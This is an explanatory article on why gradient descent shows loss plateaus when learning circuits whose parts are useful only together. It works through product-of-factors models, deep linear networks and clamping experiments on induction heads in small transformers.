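# How gradient descent learns circuits whose parts are useful only together

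## Circuits whose parts are useful only together

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights (the numbers inside it) in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the network's errors at that moment. This suits skills that can improve a little at a time. But some skills require several components, such as attention heads or single directions among the weights, to work together. A component that already does its own part correctly reduces the errors very little while the others are missing. Networks still learn many of these skills. Typically, the errors hardly fall for a long time and then drop quickly.

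### Loss, plateaus and saddle points

The training loss measures how wrong a network is, averaged over its training examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the weight's entry in the gradient. A weight whose entry is close to zero therefore hardly moves, even if it may become important later.

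A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, followed by a faster drop. One common cause is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss would still fall in some directions. Gradient descent does escape saddle points, but it can do so very slowly because the loss surface around them is often almost flat, according to *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014).

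Physicists were analysing plateaus in small networks in 1995. For deep networks whose weights start small, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) give an account of the first plateau in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. The gradient reaching any one layer is multiplied by a small factor for each other layer with small weights, so the delay grows with the number of layers that start small. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe training as moving from one saddle point to the next. Near each saddle point, the network computes only what a network with fewer neurons or attention heads could. Their analysis of the dynamics covers simplified two-layer models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally,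 that it is less certain whether attention heads in realistic language models specialise in the same way.

In a large language model, the total loss can hide a plateau because it averages over many skills. If each skill arrives suddenly but at a different time, the average still declines smoothly. Exact-match accuracy can instead make gradual learning look sudden. It gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can jump even when the probability of the right answer has been rising steadily. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported leaps in ability, but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples.

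### Two attention heads that complete a pattern

The standard example of a composite skill comes from the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text. Each layer reads from these lists and adds its results back into them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Later layers depend on it for the results of earlier layers, and it does no processing itself.

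Attention heads move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. A head computes a query from the current token's stream and a key from the stream of each token it could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that token. Where a head attends and what it copies from there are separate matters, governed by separate weights. A circuit is a set of such components together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. (Google's "Nested Learning", which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, present as a way to reduce forgetting, is a different idea with a similar name.)

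When a text contains the tokens A B and later reaches A again, a good guess for the next token is B. For instance, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the likely continuation is "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the pair of attention heads that transformers use to make this guess in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's stream. The stream at B then encodes both that this token is B and that the token before it was A. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second A, its query matches keys at positions whose preceding token was A, so the head attends to B and copies it into the prediction. Together the two heads form the induction circuit, which works for any A and B, including random tokens that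 never appeared side by side in training.

Without the induction head, the stream at B still contains the information that A came before it, but nothing uses that information to predict what follows the second A. If the previous-token head is removed instead, the induction head has nothing at B to match with the second A. An attention score depends only on the streams of the two tokens concerned, and the stream at B has no information about the token before it unless an earlier head puts it there. The induction head could still match the second A with the first, but it would then attend to the token just before the one it should copy.

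An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports this reading. One-layer transformers never formed induction heads, and a long context improved their predictions only a little. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, in a proportion set by a trainable number. This gave every head what a previous-token head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models learned to benefit from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than before.

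### How one part scales the signal for another

A model with two numbers shows why such a pair is hard to learn. Let the output be the product ab, let the target be 1, and let the loss be

L = ½(1 − ab)².

The push that gradient descent gives to a is

−∂L/∂a = b(1 − ab),

and the push on b is the same expression with a in front. So b scales the gradient for a, and a scales the gradient for b. If both start at 0.01, each feels a push of about 0.01. If b were already at 1, the push on a would be about 0.99, a hundred times stronger.

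At a = b = 0 both pushes vanish, and the point is a saddle. Moving a and b in the same direction lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. Starting from 0.01, the two numbers grow together, each making the other grow faster. While they rise tenfold to 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.4999 to 0.4901. They then rise to 0.5 in less time, and the loss falls to 0.28. The loss curve therefore shows a plateau and then a sudden improvement, even though a and b grow at a nearly constant percentage rate for most of the time. With a third factor c, the push on a includes the factor bc, so it starts out even weaker.

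In a real network, components are not single numbers, so b is replaced by how far the other component already points in its useful direction. This overlap is random at the start of training. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the overlap is usually tiny even when the weights are not. Elhage and colleagues describe something similar in the residual stream, where each head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or many thousands, and two heads that use separate parts do not interact.

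If b were held at 1 throughout, a would approach its target along a smooth curve with no plateau. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an experimental method called clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They fixed one computation of a circuit at its correct values during training to see how fast the others learned.

### Three kinds of dependency

People often say of all such skills that the parts "need each other", but the phrase covers three different situations.

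Two parts may depend on each other symmetrically, as a and b do. The query and key weights of an attention head do so because the attention score multiplies one by the other, and so do the incoming and outgoing weights of a single neuron. Zhang and colleagues show that in the simplest two-layer networks, the incoming and outgoing weights each grow at first at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Neither has to form first, and anything that helps one grow speeds up both. This mutual dependency is so common in deep networks that a plateau by itself is poor evidence of an elaborate circuit.

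In a sequential dependency, a later part works on the result of an earlier one, and the earlier part does not reduce the loss until something uses its result. The induction circuit is the usual example. When the trained model runs, the induction head depends on the previous-token head, which would copy just as well without an induction head. During training, each depends on the other, because the only gradient that reinforces the previous-token head's part in the pattern passes back through the induction head. The product rule therefore applies here too. The parts also have an order, so there is an intermediate result that one could train or supply separately, as the change to the keys in the one-layer models did.

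The remaining situation comes from the task itself. In sparse parity, the task is to determine whether an odd or even number of k hidden bits, out of n, are on. If k = 2 and the bits are random, the answer is "odd" half the time whether the first hidden bit is on or off. The second bit alone is equally uninformative, but the two together determine the answer. With larger k, even k − 1 of the hidden bits don't help predict the answer. A learner has to find all the relevant inputs at once, which gets steeply harder as k grows. We call this a joint dependency.

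The distinction affects which remedy will work. A sequential dependency comes from the way a network divides up the work, so a different architecture can remove it. Rearranging layers can't make a single bit of a parity informative, but changing the training examples can. If the hidden bits are on much more often than off, single bits begin to correlate with the answer. A real skill may involve more than one kind of dependency, and even learning parity also involves the dependency between weights that the network multiplies together.

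### Weak signals, and parts with a use of their own

Before its partners exist, a part usually gets a very weak push in the right direction, mixed with noise and with the general shrinking of weights that are not yet useful. The push is exactly zero only at special points such as a = b = 0, and random initial weights almost never land on one. Descriptions of these problems tend to say that the part gets "no signal", but if that were literally true, gradient descent could learn the skill only by luck.

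A weak gradient signal can be enough for a network to learn such a circuit. The analysis by Barak and colleagues in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that when networks learn parity, gradient descent gradually amplifies the correct solution throughout the plateau, rather than searching at random until it finds the right bits. This progress doesn't show up in the loss or the error rate. The length of the plateau then depends on how weak the signal is at first and how quickly it grows.

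Gradient descent can strengthen a part that is useful by itself even before its partners have formed. Singh and colleagues write that presumably neither the previous-token head nor the induction head is useful alone for lowering the loss. That is right for the pattern A B … A, but ordinary text contains more than repeated patterns, and each head may be useful alone there. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer transformers devote much of their capacity to heads that copy earlier tokens into the prediction, a crude form of what the second half of the induction circuit does. They also found heads that use one earlier token together with the current one to better predict the next, and knowing the previous word helps with that. Even in the artificial task that Singh and colleagues used, which requires the network to match a query with one of two labelled examples, first-layer heads contributed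 directly to lowering the loss early in training, though not by the end.

In that task, the network's accuracy plateaued at about 50 percent, whereas guessing among all five possible labels would have given 20 percent. Without the full circuit, the network had learned to choose between the two labels shown in its input, but not which of them was correct. So the induction circuit in a language model is probably not as clear an example of parts that are useful only together as the diagrams suggest, because some of its steps can start to form for other uses and the delay comes from learning the remaining steps.

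The length of the plateau matters in practice. Rawal and DeWeese point out that anything that has not emerged when the training budget runs out will be missing from the finished model. Barez and colleagues raise the converse worry that if a hazardous ability can appear with a little more training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the final one. Both concerns make it important to know what determines the plateau's length and what shortens it.

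## How plateau length grows with the number of components

Extending the two-number model to any number of components gives a formula for the length of the plateau. The length depends on how many components start far from their useful settings and how far away they start. Each additional component can make the plateau several times longer.

### A product of k factors

Let the output be the product of k numbers, let the target be 1, and let the loss be

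L = ½(1 − a₁a₂…aₖ)².

The push on each factor is the product of all the others, multiplied by the remaining error. If every factor starts at the same small value ε, each feels the same push, so they stay equal. In gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, their common value a follows

da/dt = aᵏ⁻¹(1 − aᵏ).

While a is small, the bracket is close to 1 and makes almost no difference. Without it, the time that a needs to grow from ε to 1 is

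T ≈ ln(1/ε) for k = 2,

T ≈ (1/εᵏ⁻² − 1)/(k − 2) for k ≥ 3.

| Factors | Escape time | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | (1/ε² − 1)/2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | (1/ε³ − 1)/3 | 333 | 333,000 |

One unit of time corresponds to 1,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so five factors that start at 0.1 need about 333,000 steps, compared with 2,300 for two. Leaving out the bracket loses little accuracy. When it is included, the output reaches one half after 2.3, 9.1, 49.7 and 333 units for two, three, four and five factors that start at 0.1.

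Two factors grow by a constant percentage per unit of time, so starting ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units to the wait. With three or more, the percentage rate depends on the factors' size, a, and is very low at first, so the same change makes the wait about 10 times longer for three factors and about 1,000 times longer for five. Most of that time passes near the starting point. With five factors, growth from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 292 of the 333 units, while the loss falls only from 0.49999 to 0.49968. The later drop is also more abrupt than with two factors, because the percentage rate rises as the factors grow.

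For a fixed small ε, the wait grows roughly exponentially with the number of factors. This depends on the factors starting small. If they all start at 0.5, the wait rises only from 0.7 time units with two factors to 2.3 with five.

A factor fixed at 1 drops out of the product, so the others follow exactly the equation for k − 1 factors. With five factors that start at 0.1, fixing one shortens the plateau from 333 time units to 50, and fixing a second shortens it to 9. The clamping experiments on three parts of an induction circuit apply the same idea to a transformer. A partly learned factor also helps. If one of the five stays at 0.5, the other four grow half as fast as they would if it were fixed at 1, and the plateau lasts about 100 units, less than a third of its original length.

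### Deep linear networks

The product model applies directly to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that such a network splits into independent modes if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its strength is a product with one factor per weight matrix. The target for that product is s, the strength of the correlation between the two patterns in the data.

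With two equal factors, the product u = ab has an exact solution,

u(t) = s e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is its starting value. This is an S-shaped curve, and apart from a logarithmic term, a correlation twice as strong takes half as long to learn. The formula matched simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights rather than aligned ones. It also came close for a network with a nonlinear activation function on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

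Saxe and colleagues also found that very deep networks need to be only a finite amount slower than shallow ones. Their result differs from the table above because they fixed the starting value of the whole product as depth grew, while the table fixes the starting value of each factor. In their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained linear networks with up to 100 layers and always started the product at 0.001. With 99 weight matrices, each factor then starts at about 0.93, already close to its final value. If each factor had started at 0.1, the product would have been 10⁻⁹⁹. The extra delay of a very deep network can still be long when u₀ is small, because it is proportional to 1/u₀.

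So the choice of random starting weights matters a lot in deep networks. A common choice draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that each layer preserves a signal's length on average. But over many layers, the product of the matrices amplifies a few directions strongly and shrinks most others almost to nothing. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve length in every direction. In the MNIST tests, learning time grew with depth for Gaussian starts but not for orthogonal ones. The gap was modest at about six layers and became large only in much deeper networks.

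### Vectors and matrices

In a network, each component is usually a direction among many possible ones. Suppose the target is a matrix pqᵀ, built from two vectors of length 1, and the network learns two vectors x and y whose product xyᵀ should match it. With half the squared error as the loss, x follows

dx/dt = (q·y)p − |y|²x.

The first term, the gradient signal, moves x towards p at a rate proportional to q·y, the overlap between y and its target q. The second term shrinks x, whatever its direction. The equation for y has the same form, with x and y swapped and p and q swapped.

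Random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions typically overlap with their targets by about 0.1, so at first nearly all of x and y points in useless directions. The shrinking term removes these useless parts, and the loss falls from about 1 to about one half, the loss of a network that outputs zero. This early improvement comes from removing a bad random guess. The useful overlap is still small, so the network has learned very little of the target, and the loss levels off before the S-shaped drop. The shrinking also delays the growth of the useful part, so the wait is about 3.3 units instead of 2.3.

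The plateau also depends on the rank of the target matrix, which is the number of independent vector pairs needed to build it. Simulations with 100-dimensional vectors show a plateau for ranks 1, 2 and 10, but none for rank 100, the maximum. At rank 100, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A full set of 100 random vectors covers nearly every direction, so every part of the target receives a substantial signal from the start, whereas a single pair of vectors has only one chance of a good initial overlap. The network also learns different parts at different times, which smooths the total loss curve. The plateau does not shorten steadily with rank, though, since rank 10 gives a longer one than rank 1 in these simulations.

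An attention head involves a longer product of four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In a simplified head without the usual normalisation of attention scores, the gradient for each matrix contains a factor that measures how well the opposite pair already matches its target. If this factor has the wrong sign, it pushes the matrix away from the solution. But flipping the signs of two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so there are many equivalent solutions, and one is usually nearby. In a simulation with rank-2 matrices, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly.

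These examples use squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss. Switching to cross-entropy does not remove the plateau. With a rank-2 target, the loss plateaus twice, and with a full-rank target it still does not plateau.

### Escape times in nonlinear networks

Recent theory derives the same two formulas for nonlinear networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first, every neuron contributes almost nothing to the output. Each neuron's weight vector turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, and it grows more slowly than it turns. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, and the remaining neurons start to respond to the smaller error.

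The waiting time depends on κ, the lowest power at which a neuron's weights enter its useful contribution. A linear neuron multiplies one incoming weight vector by one outgoing weight vector, so κ = 2. The neuron becomes active once its correlation with the error, multiplied by κ and added up over time, reaches a threshold. If its weights start with total size ε, the threshold is ln(1/ε) for κ = 2 and (1/ε^(κ−2) − 1)/(κ − 2) for larger κ. The table gives the same expressions with k in place of κ.

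In a simplified attention head that multiplies a value, a key and a query, κ is 3, so halving the starting weights roughly doubles the length of the plateau. For an ordinary linear neuron, halving them adds only a fixed amount of time.

The strength of the signal can matter as much as the number of factors. Kunin and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The network represented the numbers through waves of different frequencies and learned the strongest frequency first. Their lower bound on the time before the network learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times as long. They proved that their description becomes exact for one simple class of linear networks as the starting weights approach zero. There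 is no general proof yet, but simulations closely matched the description in the other cases they studied.

For deeper networks, Rawal and DeWeese proved a matching law for the first escape. They gave the first r layers small weights of size ε and left the rest at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the escape time stays bounded if r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows like 1/εʳ⁻² if r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic delay, just like a two-factor product. The layers of ordinary size barely move before the escape, so they act like factors fixed at 1.

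They tested the law with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they used one run condition to set the unknown constant, then predicted the escape times for other values of ε. The predictions closely matched the observed times. They also held on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and under ordinary minibatch training.

The wait is also inversely proportional to the length of the average of yx, where x is the input and y the target output. This is a vector average, so two features of the target can partly cancel. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features towards cancellation, escape slowed even though neither feature had become weaker. The law doesn't apply when the average is exactly zero, as it is for targets with a higher information exponent. It also covers only the first escape, so it cannot predict the wait for a skill that appears after several others.

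### Unequal starts

Equal factors make the algebra simple, but real components start at different sizes. In the product model, the square of every factor changes at the same rate,

d(aᵢ²)/dt = 2P(1 − P), where P is the whole product.

The difference aᵢ² − aⱼ² therefore never changes during gradient flow. If one factor starts large, it stays larger than the others and speeds up their growth from the beginning.

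With two factors, unequal starting values can remove the plateau without increasing the starting product. If both factors start at 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the output takes 2.3 units of time to reach one half. If they start at 1 and 0.01, the product is the same, but the output reaches one half in about 0.6 units. The unequal factors end at about 1.27 and 0.79 instead of both reaching 1.

When the factors are vectors, which layer starts larger also matters. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved the case of a single linear neuron with incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a. If a starts much larger, w turns quickly towards the useful direction. If w starts much larger, the output can grow quickly while w turns only slowly, so a good initial direction matters more. In linear networks more generally, they found that rapid learning of new features required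 balanced layers, while unbalanced ones could fit the data with little change to their internal features. In nonlinear networks, starting weights that made the earlier layers learn faster could speed up feature learning, and they shortened the delay before a network trained on modular arithmetic began to answer unseen examples correctly. A shorter plateau in the loss can thus come with a different kind of solution, so it does not by itself show that the network formed the intended components sooner.

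### Wrong signs

So far, the starting product has had the same sign as the target. An even number of negative factors makes no difference, since their signs cancel. With an odd number, the product must pass through zero, where the gradients are weakest.

If two factors start at 0.1 and −0.1 and the target is 1, both shrink towards zero and never escape. This exact balance is very unlikely with a random start. From 0.1 and −0.05, the negative factor crosses zero and both then grow. The wait is about 3.7 units, compared with 2.6 from 0.1 and 0.05. With more factors, the crossing can take far longer, because the gradient on the factor that has to cross is proportional to the product of several small numbers.

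Shamir (2018) proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that when the target for a product of k numbers has the opposite sign to the initial product, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k, even if every factor starts close to 1. In an example with seven factors, all of them first shrank together, the product became tiny, and progress almost stopped until one factor turned negative. Standard random starts with mean zero and variance one also lead to exponential times with high probability, because the factors are typically smaller than 1 in size and the product of many such factors is tiny.

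Networks with wider layers have more ways around this obstacle. A single number must pass through zero to change sign, but a matrix can change continuously into another without passing through the zero matrix. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 by 25 matrices to match minus the identity matrix. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth for two of the three kinds of random start. The third, with matrices near the identity but larger random variations, showed no such growth. Exponential delays were also not particularly common in experiments with other targets. The scalar result therefore shows that exponential delays can happen, but it would be a poor estimate of the typical delay in a wide network.

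### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer with small weights passes its input on almost unchanged. In the product model, this replaces each factor aᵢ with 1 + wᵢ. When every wᵢ starts near zero, the factors start near 1, so they do not weaken one another's gradients. With a target product of 2, for example, there is no initial plateau.

This helps when the network needs the product as a whole, but some skills need only one part of it. For two layers,

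(1 + w₁)(1 + w₂) = 1 + w₁ + w₂ + w₁w₂.

The first three terms describe paths that skip at least one layer. If a skill depends only on the last term, the gradient for w₁ is again proportional to w₂, and the plateau returns. The induction circuit has this structure, because the residual stream lacks the preceding token's identity until a head copies it there. Residual connections thus protect a deep transformer's gradients from generally shrinking with depth, but they do not replace a missing component of a particular circuit.

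### Weight decay and adaptive optimisers

Weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks all weights, works against a slow start. With decay of strength λ, the percentage growth rate of equal factors becomes

aᵏ⁻²(1 − aᵏ) − λ.

If the factors' growth rate is negative at the start, they shrink to zero and the skill never appears. For factors that start at 0.1, the decay λ must stay below about 0.1 when the skill has k = 3 components, 0.01 when k = 4 and 0.001 when k = 5. The same decay can be harmless for a skill with two components but prevent one with five from forming.

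Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, could avoid much of this slowdown if gradients had no noise. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size, so a tiny but steady gradient can still produce steps of normal length. In the noiseless product model with a learning rate of 0.001, equal factors would go from 0.1 to 1 in roughly 900 steps whether there were two or five of them. The loss would still look flat for part of that time, since five factors at 0.5 give a product of only 0.03.

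But minibatch training adds noise because each step uses a different sample of the data. If the noise in a weight's gradient is much larger than the signal, the noise determines the number that Adam divides by. The weight's average movement is then proportional to the signal again, so the plateau's length again depends strongly on the number of small factors. Shamir mentions adaptive step sizes as a possible way to avoid exponential delays but does not analyse them.

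Simulations of the matrix problem suggest that Adam does not remove plateaus. Low-rank targets still produce S-shaped curves, and full-rank targets, which had no plateau under plain gradient descent, acquire one. During this plateau, several learned vectors often grow towards the same part of the target, and some then have to turn towards another part. Adam may make this more likely by making the vectors learn at more similar speeds, but the runs were informal and used few random starts.

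## Which parts of an induction circuit wait for one another

An induction circuit consists of two attention heads, which must learn three operations before the circuit works. The first head copies the previous token. The second matches that copy with the current token, then copies the token it has found into the prediction. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that supply one of these operations ready-made and measure how quickly the others develop.

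### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss also fell faster in this window than just before or after, which left a bump in the loss curve that one-layer models did not have.

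Learning a single skill rarely visibly changes a language model's total loss, so this skill must affect many tokens. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had appeared once. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had earlier been followed by "Dursley".

The shared timing does not show that the two heads wait for each other. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, and that induction heads might be only one result. They also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training for their largest models.

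### Smeared keys

A more direct test is the change that mixes the previous token's key into each key, which Olsson and colleagues called smeared keys. A head's key at position j becomes

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where α is the head's trainable number and the function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. Olsson and colleagues report results only for models with one or two layers, so the benefits they found say little about large models.

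The one-layer model still improved abruptly, even though information about the previous token was available from the start. If induction heads were delayed only by the lack of a previous-token head, the improvement would probably have been smoother. This is only a hint that the induction head itself contains parts that depend on each other, because the model also had to learn α.

A later design mixes neighbouring values as well as keys. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) includes a proof that one layer with a single such head can represent an induction head, so the circuit no longer needs a second layer. The network may still be slow to learn it.

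### Five computations in a small transformer

Singh and colleagues looked for the remaining dependencies in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no other processing layers. Each input contained two handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. Most experiments used 50 characters and five labels, and the characters' labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help.

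After the plateau at 50 percent, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 percent. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels that it had not seen in training. For an input such as A 0 B 1 A, where the answer is 0, the circuit carries out five computations:

1. At label 0, a first-layer head attends to the character before it, A.
2. The head copies A into the residual stream at label 0.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
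4. The head matches the A in its query with the A stored at label 0, and so attends to that label.
5. The head copies label 0 into the output.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations, the values that the network computes as it runs, because clamping some of these computations with trained weights from another network worked inconsistently. A network given a trained first layer learned much faster if that layer came from a network with the same random starting weights. Different networks store the same information in different directions, and the second layer has to learn where to read it.

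For example, to clamp the first two computations, they ran each input through the network twice. In the first run, the second layer received the previous token at each label and computed its attention patterns. In the second run, it kept those patterns but received the original tokens to copy from. This makes the task slightly easier than usual, because the two kinds of information are no longer added together in the residual stream.

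### What clamping showed

Singh and colleagues ran these experiments with a single active head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token, matching, label copying | Much the same |
| All previous-token copying | Matching, label copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
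| Label copying | Previous-token copying, matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying and label copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The whole match | Label copying | A smooth exponential |

The experimenters concluded that three subcircuits interact as an induction circuit forms: previous-token copying, query-key matching and label copying. The usual account describes only two parts, with the induction head forming after a previous-token head. If only those two interacted, the induction head would develop smoothly once the previous-token head was supplied. But a sudden drop in loss remained, and it disappeared only when the experimenters also supplied either matching or label copying. This resembles the product model with three factors, in which a plateau remains after one factor is fixed and disappears after two are.

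Matching and label copying depend on each other because they are separate tasks performed by the same head. Attending more to the correct label helps only if the head copies the label it attends to into the output. While the head attends equally to both labels, better copying is of limited use because it promotes the wrong answer as much as the right one. Earlier researchers often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on matching.

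A subcircuit can have internal dependencies and still have a smooth curve. Label copying passes through value and output matrices that multiply each other, but in this network they produced no visible plateau. None of the clamps isolated previous-token copying, so the claim that it too would develop smoothly is an inference.

An unfinished part can still help the others. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed the attention pattern of one second-layer head and varied how much of its attention went to the correct label. When all of it did, the loss fell smoothly. With less accurate patterns the loss fell more slowly, and with attention split equally between the labels, the usual plateau returned while the network learned through its other heads. When the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again, with the network copying both labels and then subtracting the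 wrong one.

The correct values have to be present throughout training. When Singh and colleagues instead inserted perfect matching into each snapshot from an ordinary run, label copying also seemed to improve suddenly, because in that run it had developed alongside a matching part that was still poor.

The main results held across five random starts. In a different small model, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found that previous-token heads and induction heads took on their separate roles as the loss dropped. This confirms the structure of the circuit but doesn't show which parts delay the others.

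Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, reached a similar division through theory. They proved that for a broad class of lookup tasks, certain simple arrangements of the weights stay simple throughout training. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe such an arrangement, and only four grew much. Three make up the induction circuit: attention to the previous token, matching, and reading out the token found. The fourth links a token directly to a memorised partner. Training only these four numbers closely followed ordinary training. But the theory fixes in advance how heads copy information into the stream, so it does not test whether that step also causes a delay. An earlier paper on two-layer models, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), has theorems on how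 long the circuit takes to emerge.

### More classes slow matching, more labels slow copying

The division into subcircuits also explains why some versions of the task have longer plateaus. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding either character classes or labels delayed the drop in loss, so the two causes could not be distinguished from the ordinary loss curve alone. Clamping showed that adding classes made matching slower to learn but left label copying as quick as before, while adding labels made copying much slower but not matching.

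This makes sense, because a larger set of characters requires finer comparisons and a larger set of labels requires more precise copying. The result held for most random starts, but the full network sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

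### Spare heads shorten the wait

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest after training lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads together could make up for its loss. Removing any other head had almost no effect. When only one head was kept, the strongest reached 98 percent accuracy, another reached 75 percent, and some reached only about 65 percent.

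Each of the eight second-layer heads learned to solve the task almost perfectly when it was the only one active from the start of training, but later than the full network did. With the strongest head and one other, learning was nearly as fast as with all eight. Spare heads may help because each starts in a different random position, which gives the network more chances of a good initial overlap. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. The head that learned fastest alone also emerged first in the full network, but the other heads did not emerge in the order of how fast they learned alone.

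The first layer also had redundant heads. Three of its eight heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five mainly helped with label copying, so the subcircuits do not correspond neatly to separate heads. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight to attend to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly, probably because no first-layer head was left to help with copying.

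Larger models also keep several induction heads. In three language models with about a billion parameters in use at a time, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found circuits of three to six heads. The circuits reached that size within the first 6 to 25 billion training tokens and then stopped growing.

In a three-layer model, different pairs of layers can fill the same two roles. Musat and colleagues trained such a model with one head per layer, which allows three different induction circuits. The starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, but it did not always learn a circuit whose own parts started strong. Two of the circuits shared a previous-token head and helped each other, while the third competed with both for the same layers.

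### Parts that form for another purpose

A network can learn one part of an induction circuit because a different skill uses it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues returned to the Omniglot task in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using 12,800 classes and permanent labels. The network could now look up a character's label in the input, as an induction circuit does, or remember the label and use the input only to find a copy of it. It learned the lookup first and later switched to remembering. During the switch, the second layer barely changed, while first-layer heads shifted their attention from the previous token to the current one.

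When the labels changed from one input to the next, so that only lookup could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. The researchers then took the second layer and output weights from a network that had finished learning the permanent labels, copied them into a new network, and kept them fixed. The new network learned lookup quickly.

They also tried weights from a network whose training had never required lookup. Its second layer worked as a ready-made part if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. So a second skill can shorten the plateau of the first, but only for a limited time.

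Memorisation can also slow the circuit's formation. Musat and colleagues proved that once a model has memorised the common pairs, the gradient for the induction circuit is multiplied by roughly the fraction of examples that memorisation gets wrong. If 10 percent of queries involve rare tokens, and the usual partner is wrong for 10 percent of the rest, that fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the gradient falls to about a fifth of its former size.

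### Circuits that form in several phases

Some skills have partial solutions that reduce the loss on their own, and these can divide one long plateau into several. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. The input contained four labelled examples from one task, followed by an item that was not among them, so the network had to infer the task instead of copying an answer.

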